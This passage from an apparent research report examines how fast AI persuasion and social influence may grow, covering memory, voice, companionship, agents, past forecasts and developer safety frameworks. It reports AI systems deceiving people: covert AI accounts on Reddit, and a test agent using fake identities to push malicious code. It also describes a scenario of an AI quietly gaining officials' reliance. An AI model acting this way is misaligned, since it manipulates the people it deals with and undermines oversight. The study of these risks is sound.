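Even so, ToMBench could not have recorded a large leap after o3. With progress at 3 points a year, a moderate discontinuity would require a gain of more than 30 points in one year, and o3 was only 18 points below the maximum score. A model that understood people far better than any human does would score only a little higher than o3, so its result would look like steady progress.

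Models still score well below the maximum on HopToM, but there are no results from earlier models to show a trend. Researchers keep replacing social tests as models master them, and each new test is first run on the models available at the time. Running older models on the new tests would fill much of this gap. The weights of many open models from 2023 onwards are still available, so a few weeks' work could produce a series covering more than three years. If accuracy at the second and third orders turned out to have risen a little with each generation, that would be the first good evidence for the gradual view on this skill. If accuracy had stayed flat while mathematics scores rose sharply, the case that this skill lags behind mathematics would be much stronger.

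## Whether memory, voice and deployment as agents change the pace

Most persuasion experiments have a model chat by text with a stranger for about ten minutes. Companies are now adding features such as memory of past conversations, a voice, a face, and tools that let the model start conversations. These could increase both the system's skill, meaning how far one conversation moves one listener, and its reach, meaning how many people it talks to and how often.

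An AI's effect on public opinion can depend more on how many people it talks to than on how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign's AI shifts the opinions of the voters it talks to by an average of 13 percentage points (pp), and it talks to 1% of voters. Average opinion among all voters then moves by 0.13 pp. Making the AI 50% more persuasive would raise that to about 0.2 pp, while talking to 10% of voters would raise it to 1.3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note in their 2026 paper that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

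Reach can also change much faster, for example when a company adds a chatbot to an app that people already use.

### From messages to conversations

In the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The messages alone moved opinion by about 7 percentage points for both models, as calculated from the relative and absolute gains from conversation.

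Moving from single messages to conversation was a jump, because it needed no better model. Chatbots have held conversations for years, though, so this jump can't happen again. Part of the gain may also come from the amount of text, which explains most of AI's lead over human experts. A seven-turn conversation contains much more text than a 200-word message. Comparing a conversation with a single message of the same length would show how much the back-and-forth adds by itself.

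Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis compared AI with human persuaders. When they looked at format alone, AI's lead did not differ significantly between conversations and single messages. But humans also do better when they can answer back, so AI could gain from conversation without its lead growing. The analysis also had only five results from conversations and seven from single messages.

Conversation may also make later progress steeper, because it gives better models more chances to use their ability. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to a particular client, ran five models through six-turn debates and had another model score each debate after every turn. The stronger models' scores kept rising as the debate went on, while the weaker models' scores levelled off sooner and the smaller models tended to repeat themselves. But the judging model may give longer transcripts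 higher scores just because they are longer, so the result needs to be checked with people.

The chat window may add very little persuasive power by itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose products using either a search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants picked one, not significantly more than with the search page. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning participants that the chatbot would promote some products lowered this only to 55.5%.

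A shop that already has a chatbot could make that change in an afternoon by editing the chatbot's instructions. Its customers would see a jump of 34 percentage points even though the model's skill hadn't changed.

### What a profile adds

A common fear is that AI will persuade people by knowing all about them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions of this in 2025.

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons the participant had written for it, into the model's prompt.
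- They trained models on conversations labelled with the participants' opinions and reasons and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose between drafts.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Based on the scaling trend for all models, doubling a model's compute would add slightly more than that average. A moderate discontinuity within one year would require a gain about 28 times as large.

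Other results are less consistent. Personal information gave GPT-4 its edge in Salvi and colleagues' debate trial, but Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis reports just 300 participants for each of the trial's two comparisons and includes no other study that tested personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a system that guesses badly about its listener would do better to use a generic appeal.

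Some of the evidence for personalisation comes from weak comparisons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a set of political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis. Every participant in the first three experiments received personalised answers. Only the fourth included a group that didn't, and the paper counts personalisation as ineffective in that experiment.

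A detailed profile probably adds so little partly because a chatbot without one can learn the most useful parts by talking to the person. Someone who opposes a higher pension age because his job is hard on his back will usually say so by the second turn. Another likely reason is that a profile mostly describes the groups a person belongs to. Knowing that someone is 58 and votes Labour narrows down her opinions but doesn't show which argument will persuade her, and presenting many relevant facts seems to work on nearly everyone.

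### What months of memory might add

Memory could hold a record of what has already worked on a person, which a profile lacks. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for persuading the same persona in conversations spread over years. The design keeps records of what happened in earlier sessions, how trusting and receptive the persona is now, which strategies succeeded, and how the persona makes concessions.

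*Ψ-Bench* gives some reason to expect a gain from memory. The tested models persuaded significantly better when they could see the client's full profile. If a model is playing the client from that same profile, however, the persuader can see the instructions the client is following. The gain may be smaller with real people, who don't come with a complete and accurate description and don't always behave as one would predict.

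Learning what works on one person is also slow. Suppose that strategy A moves a listener 3 points further than strategy B, and that her answers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points for unrelated reasons. The formula that gave 6,300 people for comparing two versions of a model gives about 174 conversations with each strategy here. At one conversation a week, testing both would take more than six years. A system could learn faster by pooling records from similar people, or by noticing remarks such as "stop sending me statistics". But pooling depends more on having millions of users than on a long memory of any one of them, and noticing such remarks requires only careful reading.

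Two large trials have compared chatbots with and without memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants, chosen at random, used a version that could see their earlier conversations. Participants rated that version's memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without memory. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, but it shifted their ratings of the model about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend".

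In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had a memory of the earlier days for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant for another, and neither for the third. People felt closer to the model each day, and this closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups.

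After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the group without personalisation. The memory system had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the most likely cause is the instruction to personalise, which both groups' models had received. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially for the group that had filled in the questionnaire.

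Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details people gave away rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without it. This suggests a slow feedback loop, in which a system that remembers may end up with more to remember. The analysis was exploratory, and they didn't correct it for the number of outcomes they examined.

Neither trial measured whether memory makes a model better at changing opinions, and a month is short compared with the years some people will spend with one assistant. Still, a large jump from memory would probably have shown up at least slightly in how useful, likeable or close the model seemed. So far, personal data has been shown to have a small effect on persuasion, but memory has not been shown to have any.

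### Voice and faces

Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI tested how much its voice could shift people's opinions. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to audio clips or held spoken conversations, with an AI or a human as the speaker. The AI's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the effects of both the clips and the conversations were within a point of zero.

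That model is two years old, and the test compared AI with people. Comparing the same AI speaking and typing would be more useful for judging the pace of progress, but there is little evidence on this.

*Future You* (2025) gave people a conversation with a simulated older version of themselves, by text, voice or animated avatar. Ratings of trust, engagement and persuasion didn't differ significantly between the formats, but with about 23 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than 0.8 standard deviations. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude 4 improved the system by 40.8% on the researchers' measures, so they judged that model quality matters more than format. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, an AI that spoke aloud was more persuasive than a control conversation, but only 24 people heard it, and they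 could read a transcript as they listened.

The largest direct comparison does favour a voice and a face. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a typed chatbot, one of four talking avatars, or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an ordinary unnamed woman. Before and after, participants made four choices, each between an ordinary product and one with less packaging.

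The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison for the chatbot, since neither had a famous identity or a special strategy. People who talked with her chose an average of 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot, or 10 percentage points more per choice. The chatbot group chose no more of these products than people who had no conversation.

The whale had a significant advantage over the chatbot on environmental attitudes, but the unnamed woman did not. Willingness to donate didn't differ between the groups. About half the participants came back two months later, when only the whale's group was still choosing significantly more low-packaging products than the people who had talked to nobody.

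The chatbot's poor result is strange, given how persuasive typed AI has been elsewhere, but the instructions may explain it. All the systems had the same facts about packaging, but they could bring up only one comparison and otherwise had to wait until asked before quoting figures. This made the test fair between formats, but it also kept the chatbot from freely offering facts, which is what typed AI does best. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the voice from the effects of the face and of participants speaking aloud, and nobody had to buy anything.

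Speech could also remove much of AI's lead over human experts. In the 2026 experiments, elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say more than four times as much by phone as at a keyboard. The AI would have to slow down to the same speed to be understood, and its 1,900 words would take nearly 13 minutes to say. In text, much of the AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed and shortened its messages.

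Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies that found only a small benefit from using video instead of text for political messages, and no benefit from adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations. They still regard speech and face-to-face meetings as open questions, and some people expect human warmth to matter more when the listener can hear or see it.

Voice could increase AI's reach much more than its skill. Many people who would never type to a chatbot for 14 minutes will answer the telephone, and older people may be among them. The jump in reach would come when automated calls become cheap and convincing enough for widespread use. In one experiment, voice brought a modest gain in skill on one kind of choice, and the other experiments show no clear change.

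### Months with the same companion

A persuader the listener already trusts may not need better arguments. The AI and human persuaders in the 2026 contest were all strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective.

Their September 2026 follow-up also shows that little of a single conversation's effect lasts. AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from between 4 and 8 pp to 1.5 pp after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' own effect was no longer detectable. When people who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 some months later, neither AI's effect on donations nor the canvassers' was detectable. The researchers leave to future work whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

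Kirk and colleagues tested how a month of daily contact with a model affects attachment. They altered the model's internal workings to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. They could set the strength anywhere from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm, humorous and full of claims about its own feelings), where 0 is the unaltered model.

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warm versions, even though participants felt less understood over time. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. After the month, the warm versions had made no difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression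 or general wellbeing.

A developer who judged these models by users' first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm model and miss the attachment that develops later. This matters for forecasting because people usually compare models on short conversations.

Closeness might also make people more open to advice. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that willingness to follow the model's advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session in every group. At that pace, a month of daily use would produce an implausibly large rise of more than 2 standard deviations, so the increase presumably levels off. The topic also changed each day, so the rise may partly reflect later topics producing advice that was easier to take.

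Developers seem to be moving steadily in this direction. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior, using a scale from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. This is a gradual trend, and one of the few measured for a social trait across many models.

Users' attachment may not keep rising as models get warmer. It peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and was lower at 1.0, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. The median model of 2025 was at about 0.28. If developers keep making models warmer, each increase should add less attachment, and eventually none.

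The evidence on whether AI companions help people is mixed, and much of it depends on what the companion is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. It also cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI, although the two people had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness companion did better than those without one.

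*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with other people. This doesn't establish that the companionship is the cause, since people whose friendships are already failing may turn to AI more.

A long relationship with users more clearly affects when AI gains influence than how skilled it is. If 50 million people started using a new companion on the same day, their attachment to it would keep growing for weeks even though the model stayed the same. Measuring its influence at launch would therefore underestimate its eventual effect.

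### Agents and repeated attempts

Agents can research their targets, contact them repeatedly and work from many accounts at once. Each of these gives a model more or better chances to persuade people, even if its persuasive skill hasn't improved.

Suppose each attempt to persuade somebody has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

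1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which comes to 87% for 100 attempts. Attempts can also stand in for skill. A system with half the success rate gets to the same 87% with 200 attempts, so a cheap model that tries often can match a better one that tries seldom.

Attempts are often not independent, though, and the table shows two ways this can happen. In the third column, one person in twenty has a 40% chance of giving in on each attempt and the rest never give in, so the average chance on a first attempt is still 2%. In the last column, each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the target blocks the sender for good.

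| Attempts on one person | Independent attempts | Only one person in 20 can be persuaded | 5% risk of a block after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 15% |
| 35 | 51% | 5% | 27% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% | 29% |
| 200 | 98% | 5% | 29% |

Persistence with one target therefore soon stops helping if the target is stubborn or suspicious. But even when only one person in twenty can be persuaded, trying each of 100 randomly chosen people once gives an 87% chance of persuading at least one. An agent is therefore far more useful to a fraudster who will take anyone's money than to someone who has to win over one particular judge or manager.

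Targets can also warn each other, so attempts again tend to fail together. If a message is sent to 100 people and the first ten report it, a filter may stop the other ninety from seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent in one of its tests had used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Repeated attempts could raise an attacker's chance of success quickly but continuously. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the number of independent attempts an attacker can afford doubles every year, starting from one. The chance that at least one succeeds then rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 48%, 73% and 92%. Most of the increase comes in three or four years, which would feel abrupt, but anyone who knew the cost of an attempt and its success rate could have predicted it. A sudden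 price cut or a new product that made agents easy to run could still compress several of those doublings into one year.

### What agents have done so far

Cicero, Meta's AI for playing the game Diplomacy, is the best early example of adding planning to conversation. A separate program planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

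This could encourage people who expect jumps, because two existing kinds of program did together what neither could do alone. But Diplomacy has seven players, fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, so a program can calculate what each alliance is worth, while an agent trying to win support inside a company has no such list.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In a draft of their results, they claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as the human baseline. The experiment became public in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators and users protested.

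That result calls for some caution because the draft never went through peer review and people on this forum ask others to change their minds. But it does show that AI could take part in an ordinary community for months without being exposed, which no experiment with paid participants can show.

Several accounts that pretend to agree with one another might add pressure that a single persuader can't. The nearest evidence comes from *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), in which a second AI joined the conversation and acted as if the first had either convinced it or failed to. Participants rated the first AI as more persuasive when the second acted convinced than when it didn't. However, neither condition differed significantly from the control, so the study didn't show that adding a convinced AI helps. The ratings also measured how persuasive the AI seemed, not whether participants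 changed their minds, and fifty accounts may have a different effect from one.

Agents' reach is also limited. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an agent still has to get past identity checks on social networks and messaging services, and they expect those checks to tighten as AI improves. Distrust of AI may be a weaker limit, since researchers haven't found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. The number of agents can grow a thousandfold without any increase in the number of voters or the time they have to read, so once every campaign runs agents, each additional message faces more competition.

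Of the changes considered here, deployment as agents is the most likely to suddenly increase AI's influence. The increase would come from wider reach, so a test in which one model has one conversation with each volunteer would show no change when it happened.

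## Forecasts of persuasive and social AI, and how they have fared

Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting what AI could say to people, but worse at predicting how people would use it. Most of the forecasts include dates, but some are worded so vaguely that their accuracy depends on how one interprets them.

### Altman on superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Smartprix's *Sam Altman Expresses Concerns About AI’s “Superhuman Persuasion” Abilities* reported the post at the time. Altman gave no date and didn't define "superhuman", which could mean at least four things.

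| Meaning of "superhuman" | Does the 2026 evidence meet it? |
|---|---|
| More persuasive than an ordinary person | Yes, in typed conversation |
| More persuasive than the best available experts | Yes, in typed conversation |
| More persuasive than experts with the same time and number of words | No, AI and coached debaters were level |
| Able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything | No, about half of those who began opposed ended up in favour |

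The second meaning is the most natural, since people call a chess program superhuman without requiring it to be as slow as a grandmaster. Under that meaning, the first half of Altman's prediction has come true for text. The second half, "well before", can't be judged until AI is superhuman at general intelligence. But his prediction has already proved more accurate than any forecast that persuasion would be among the last skills AI would master.

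Cowen (2025) interviewed Altman two years later in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. According to the published summary, Altman was by then more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. This worry is more about reach than skill, because a slight bias in a model's answers could matter if enough people rely on them. Altman said that users consistently reported trusting ChatGPT more than any other product from a big technology company. He also said that people trust other people far more than AI, even when they shouldn't. Anyone forecasting AI's influence has to guess which kind of trust will matter more.

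### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published the most detailed early forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He wrote it as a year-by-year story and said he fully expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. On a generous reading, Cicero did so in 2022. In an interview about his record in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo called Cicero's result "kind of cheating". As he remembered it, Cicero matched people only when they didn't know one of the players was an AI, because players who knew could have tricked it into giving up its resources. His forecast was therefore about three years too late for ordinary anonymous play. It is less clear when AI passed, or will pass, the stricter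 test of matching players who know an AI is in the game.

His largest error was about propaganda. In his story, political campaigns in 2024 train models on polling data to find the content that moves people towards a chosen opinion. Chatbots also learn to nudge users towards "better" views. By 2026 this propaganda has improved "surprisingly fast", and the internet has split into four territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

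The writer Scott Alexander concluded in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that the rise in AI propaganda had "failed to materialize". Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but he remained very unsure and thought the effect might be negligible or might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. The people who run networks of fake accounts know more, but they don't publish their results.

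The technique he described does work. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 learned from measured changes in opinion, much as his imagined campaigns did. What he got wrong was how readily powerful organisations would adopt such methods. He offered Collier several possible reasons:

- Governments, parties and companies may have been slower to use the technology than he feared, though he had begun to doubt this explanation.
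- Technology companies became less willing to take political sides openly, which removed much of the pressure for separate internets.
- A company that wanted to shift its users' views would have to measure whether it was succeeding and train on the result, which is a substantial technical problem.

Collier added that developers seem to find it hard to give a model unusual politics, because models tend to reflect the texts that their developers treat as high quality. Kokotajlo found this plausible but pointed out that a company doing it competently would tilt the model only very slightly, and outsiders would struggle to see the tilt in the model's answers.

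He made the opposite error about ordinary chatbots. In his scenario for 2024, chatbots are fun for a certain kind of user, but most of those people already use them and growth has slowed. He expected hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and told Collier that the real figure was already in the billions. He also imagined AI friends that would chat with people while playing video games with them, and later admitted that he hadn't thought about how expensive it would be for a model to process the video.

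These errors fit Christiano's argument about effort, since far more customers wanted a helpful chatbot than a machine to change voters' minds.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the story.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 correct, 9 in between and 7 wrong. (The original table has an addition error and lists the last two totals as 8 and 6.) The grader spent only about an hour and mostly went by intuition, but had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about its effects on society. If so, forecasts of persuasive skill deserve more trust than forecasts of elections decided by AI.

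### Political skill in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), puts the biggest improvement in social skill in late 2027. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems increasingly take over its research. The scenario has two endings, and the last two rows of the table below come from the one in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

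| Date in the scenario | Social or political development |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" |
| October 2027 | A newspaper reveals tests showing extreme persuasive ability |
| November 2027 | The newest AI is better at office politics than any group of humans |
| December 2027 | It is more engaging to talk to than any human, and senior officials begin to rely on it |

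This scenario puts dates on the spillover argument. In September, an AI system becomes better than any human at AI research and designs its successor, which arrives in November. Nobody has trained the successor specifically for politics. It learns on its own from available material, and it can read the company's emails and internal messages, which contain plenty of evidence about the people it tries to influence.

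Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to reverse Altman's order, since their AI masters politics after research, but both forecasts could be right because their scenario involves a harder skill. Winning a typed argument with a stranger takes minutes, while the AI in the scenario has to manage a committee, anticipate what evidence would alarm its members and keep their trust for months. AI could be superhuman at such arguments long before it is superhuman at politics.

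The scenario's appendix says it deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. The AI in the scenario lobbies in ordinary ways, gives unusually good advice and tells officials that it is trustworthy, which many of them already believe. The appendix suggests the plot would still work if the AI were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. Evidence of a ceiling on persuasion would therefore do little to weaken the scenario, which depends more on officials' reliance on the AI.

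Alexander expected hacking to matter earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that it would be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, partly because AI was improving so quickly at coding.

It is too early to grade the scenario's political forecasts, but AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. If the whole scenario ran at that speed from its publication in April 2025, "superhuman politicking" would take about 48 months instead of 31, arriving in roughly April 2029 instead of November 2027.

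That conversion is shaky because the measures they discuss include coding tests, revenue, company valuations and computing power, but not persuasion or political skill. The pace varied widely even among those measures, with scores on a coding test rising much more slowly than predicted and OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeding the forecast. Social skill could be ahead of the 65% or behind it.

### Three ways to forecast the pace

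One way to forecast AI's persuasive effect is to extrapolate from past measurements. The effect averaged about 13 percentage points (pp) in the 2026 experiments. Growth in compute alone might add about 1.1 pp a year, which would bring the average to about 16 pp in 2029. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 experiments suggests an increase of 2.4 pp a year, which would bring it to about 20 pp in the same year.

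This assumes that future experiments will use similar listeners, issues and conversation lengths, and that no new training method will change the rate. It also can't work indefinitely, because the opinion scale stops at 100. If the average participant starts at 45, the largest possible effect is 55 pp, and the last few points are likely to be much harder to win than the first.

A forecaster can instead tie persuasion to general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which has a much longer record than any persuasion experiment. The forecast is then

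predicted gain in pp = expected rise in the index × pp of persuasion per index point

If the index rises by 15 points next year and each point goes with 0.2 pp of persuasion, the predicted gain is 3 pp. The forecast of the index might be fairly reliable, but the persuasion gain per point has to be estimated from the same scarce experiments as before. The method also assumes that persuasion depends on general ability in a stable way. But Grok 4 was strong by general measures and weak at persuasion, and GPT-4o became much more persuasive between two versions that researchers believe were the same size. The index may therefore be more useful for forecasting the average persuasiveness of many models over several years than that of the next release.

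Experts can consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as a company's plans to train for persuasion. They can also estimate the probability that progress will jump, which neither a straight line nor an index provides. But this assumes that they know enough about persuasion to judge, and their record on AI is mixed. The AI Futures Project reports that, in a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on a coding test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

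Experts who agree about test scores may still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on tests, but it also notes that someone could expect human-level AI later simply because they think the tests are a poor guide to it. Similarly, two experts could agree that AI's persuasive effect will reach 20 percentage points but disagree about whether that would change an election.

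Existing forecasting questions don't settle this either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about the first general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. This partly tests social skill, but the same system must also assemble a model car, so the forecast date may reflect progress in robotics. A better question, perhaps for the Forecasting Research Institute's panels of experts and superforecasters, would be how likely next year's best model is to exceed, say, 25 percentage points in one specified experiment.

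### Why there is no long series

All three methods would work better if the same experiment were repeated every year, but no long series of such experiments exists. Models that can hold a useful conversation have been widely available only since late 2022, so any series would be short. Each round would also need thousands of paid participants.

Researchers also have good reasons to change the design of their studies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested single messages in 2024, conversations in 2025, and live contests with experts in 2026. Each change let them answer a question they couldn't answer with the previous design. If they had kept testing single messages, they would have measured a format in which the best models were already about equally persuasive.

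Even if researchers kept the same experimental design, conditions would change over time. An argument about the state pension age may work differently after a government changes that age, and listeners who use chatbots every day may respond differently from those who have never used one. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers can't always retest them under new conditions. Including the same open model in every experiment would give researchers a constant basis for comparison.

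### How developers treat the risk

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four potentially catastrophic risks. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set levels of concern for persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. When the company assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated only persuasion above low.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework focused on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

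This is a reasonable way to deal with a campaign that breaks the rules. It does less about the accidental persuasion that Altman described six months later, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI also adopted this approach only weeks after releasing the version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues later found to be over a third more persuasive than its predecessor. A company that looks for misuse after release may learn about such a gain only once millions of people are using the model.

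In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It called the approach exploratory and expected this kind of harm to develop slowly enough for society's existing defences to help.

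That expectation is itself a forecast of gradual change. It is easier to defend for skill than for reach.

Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new level. In March 2026 it described experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model could change beliefs and behaviour when researchers told it to manipulate people, but its success varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict its success. A developer that only counted such tactics in transcripts could therefore miss a sharp rise in their effect. To detect one, it would have to keep testing new versions on people, including updates released under an old name.
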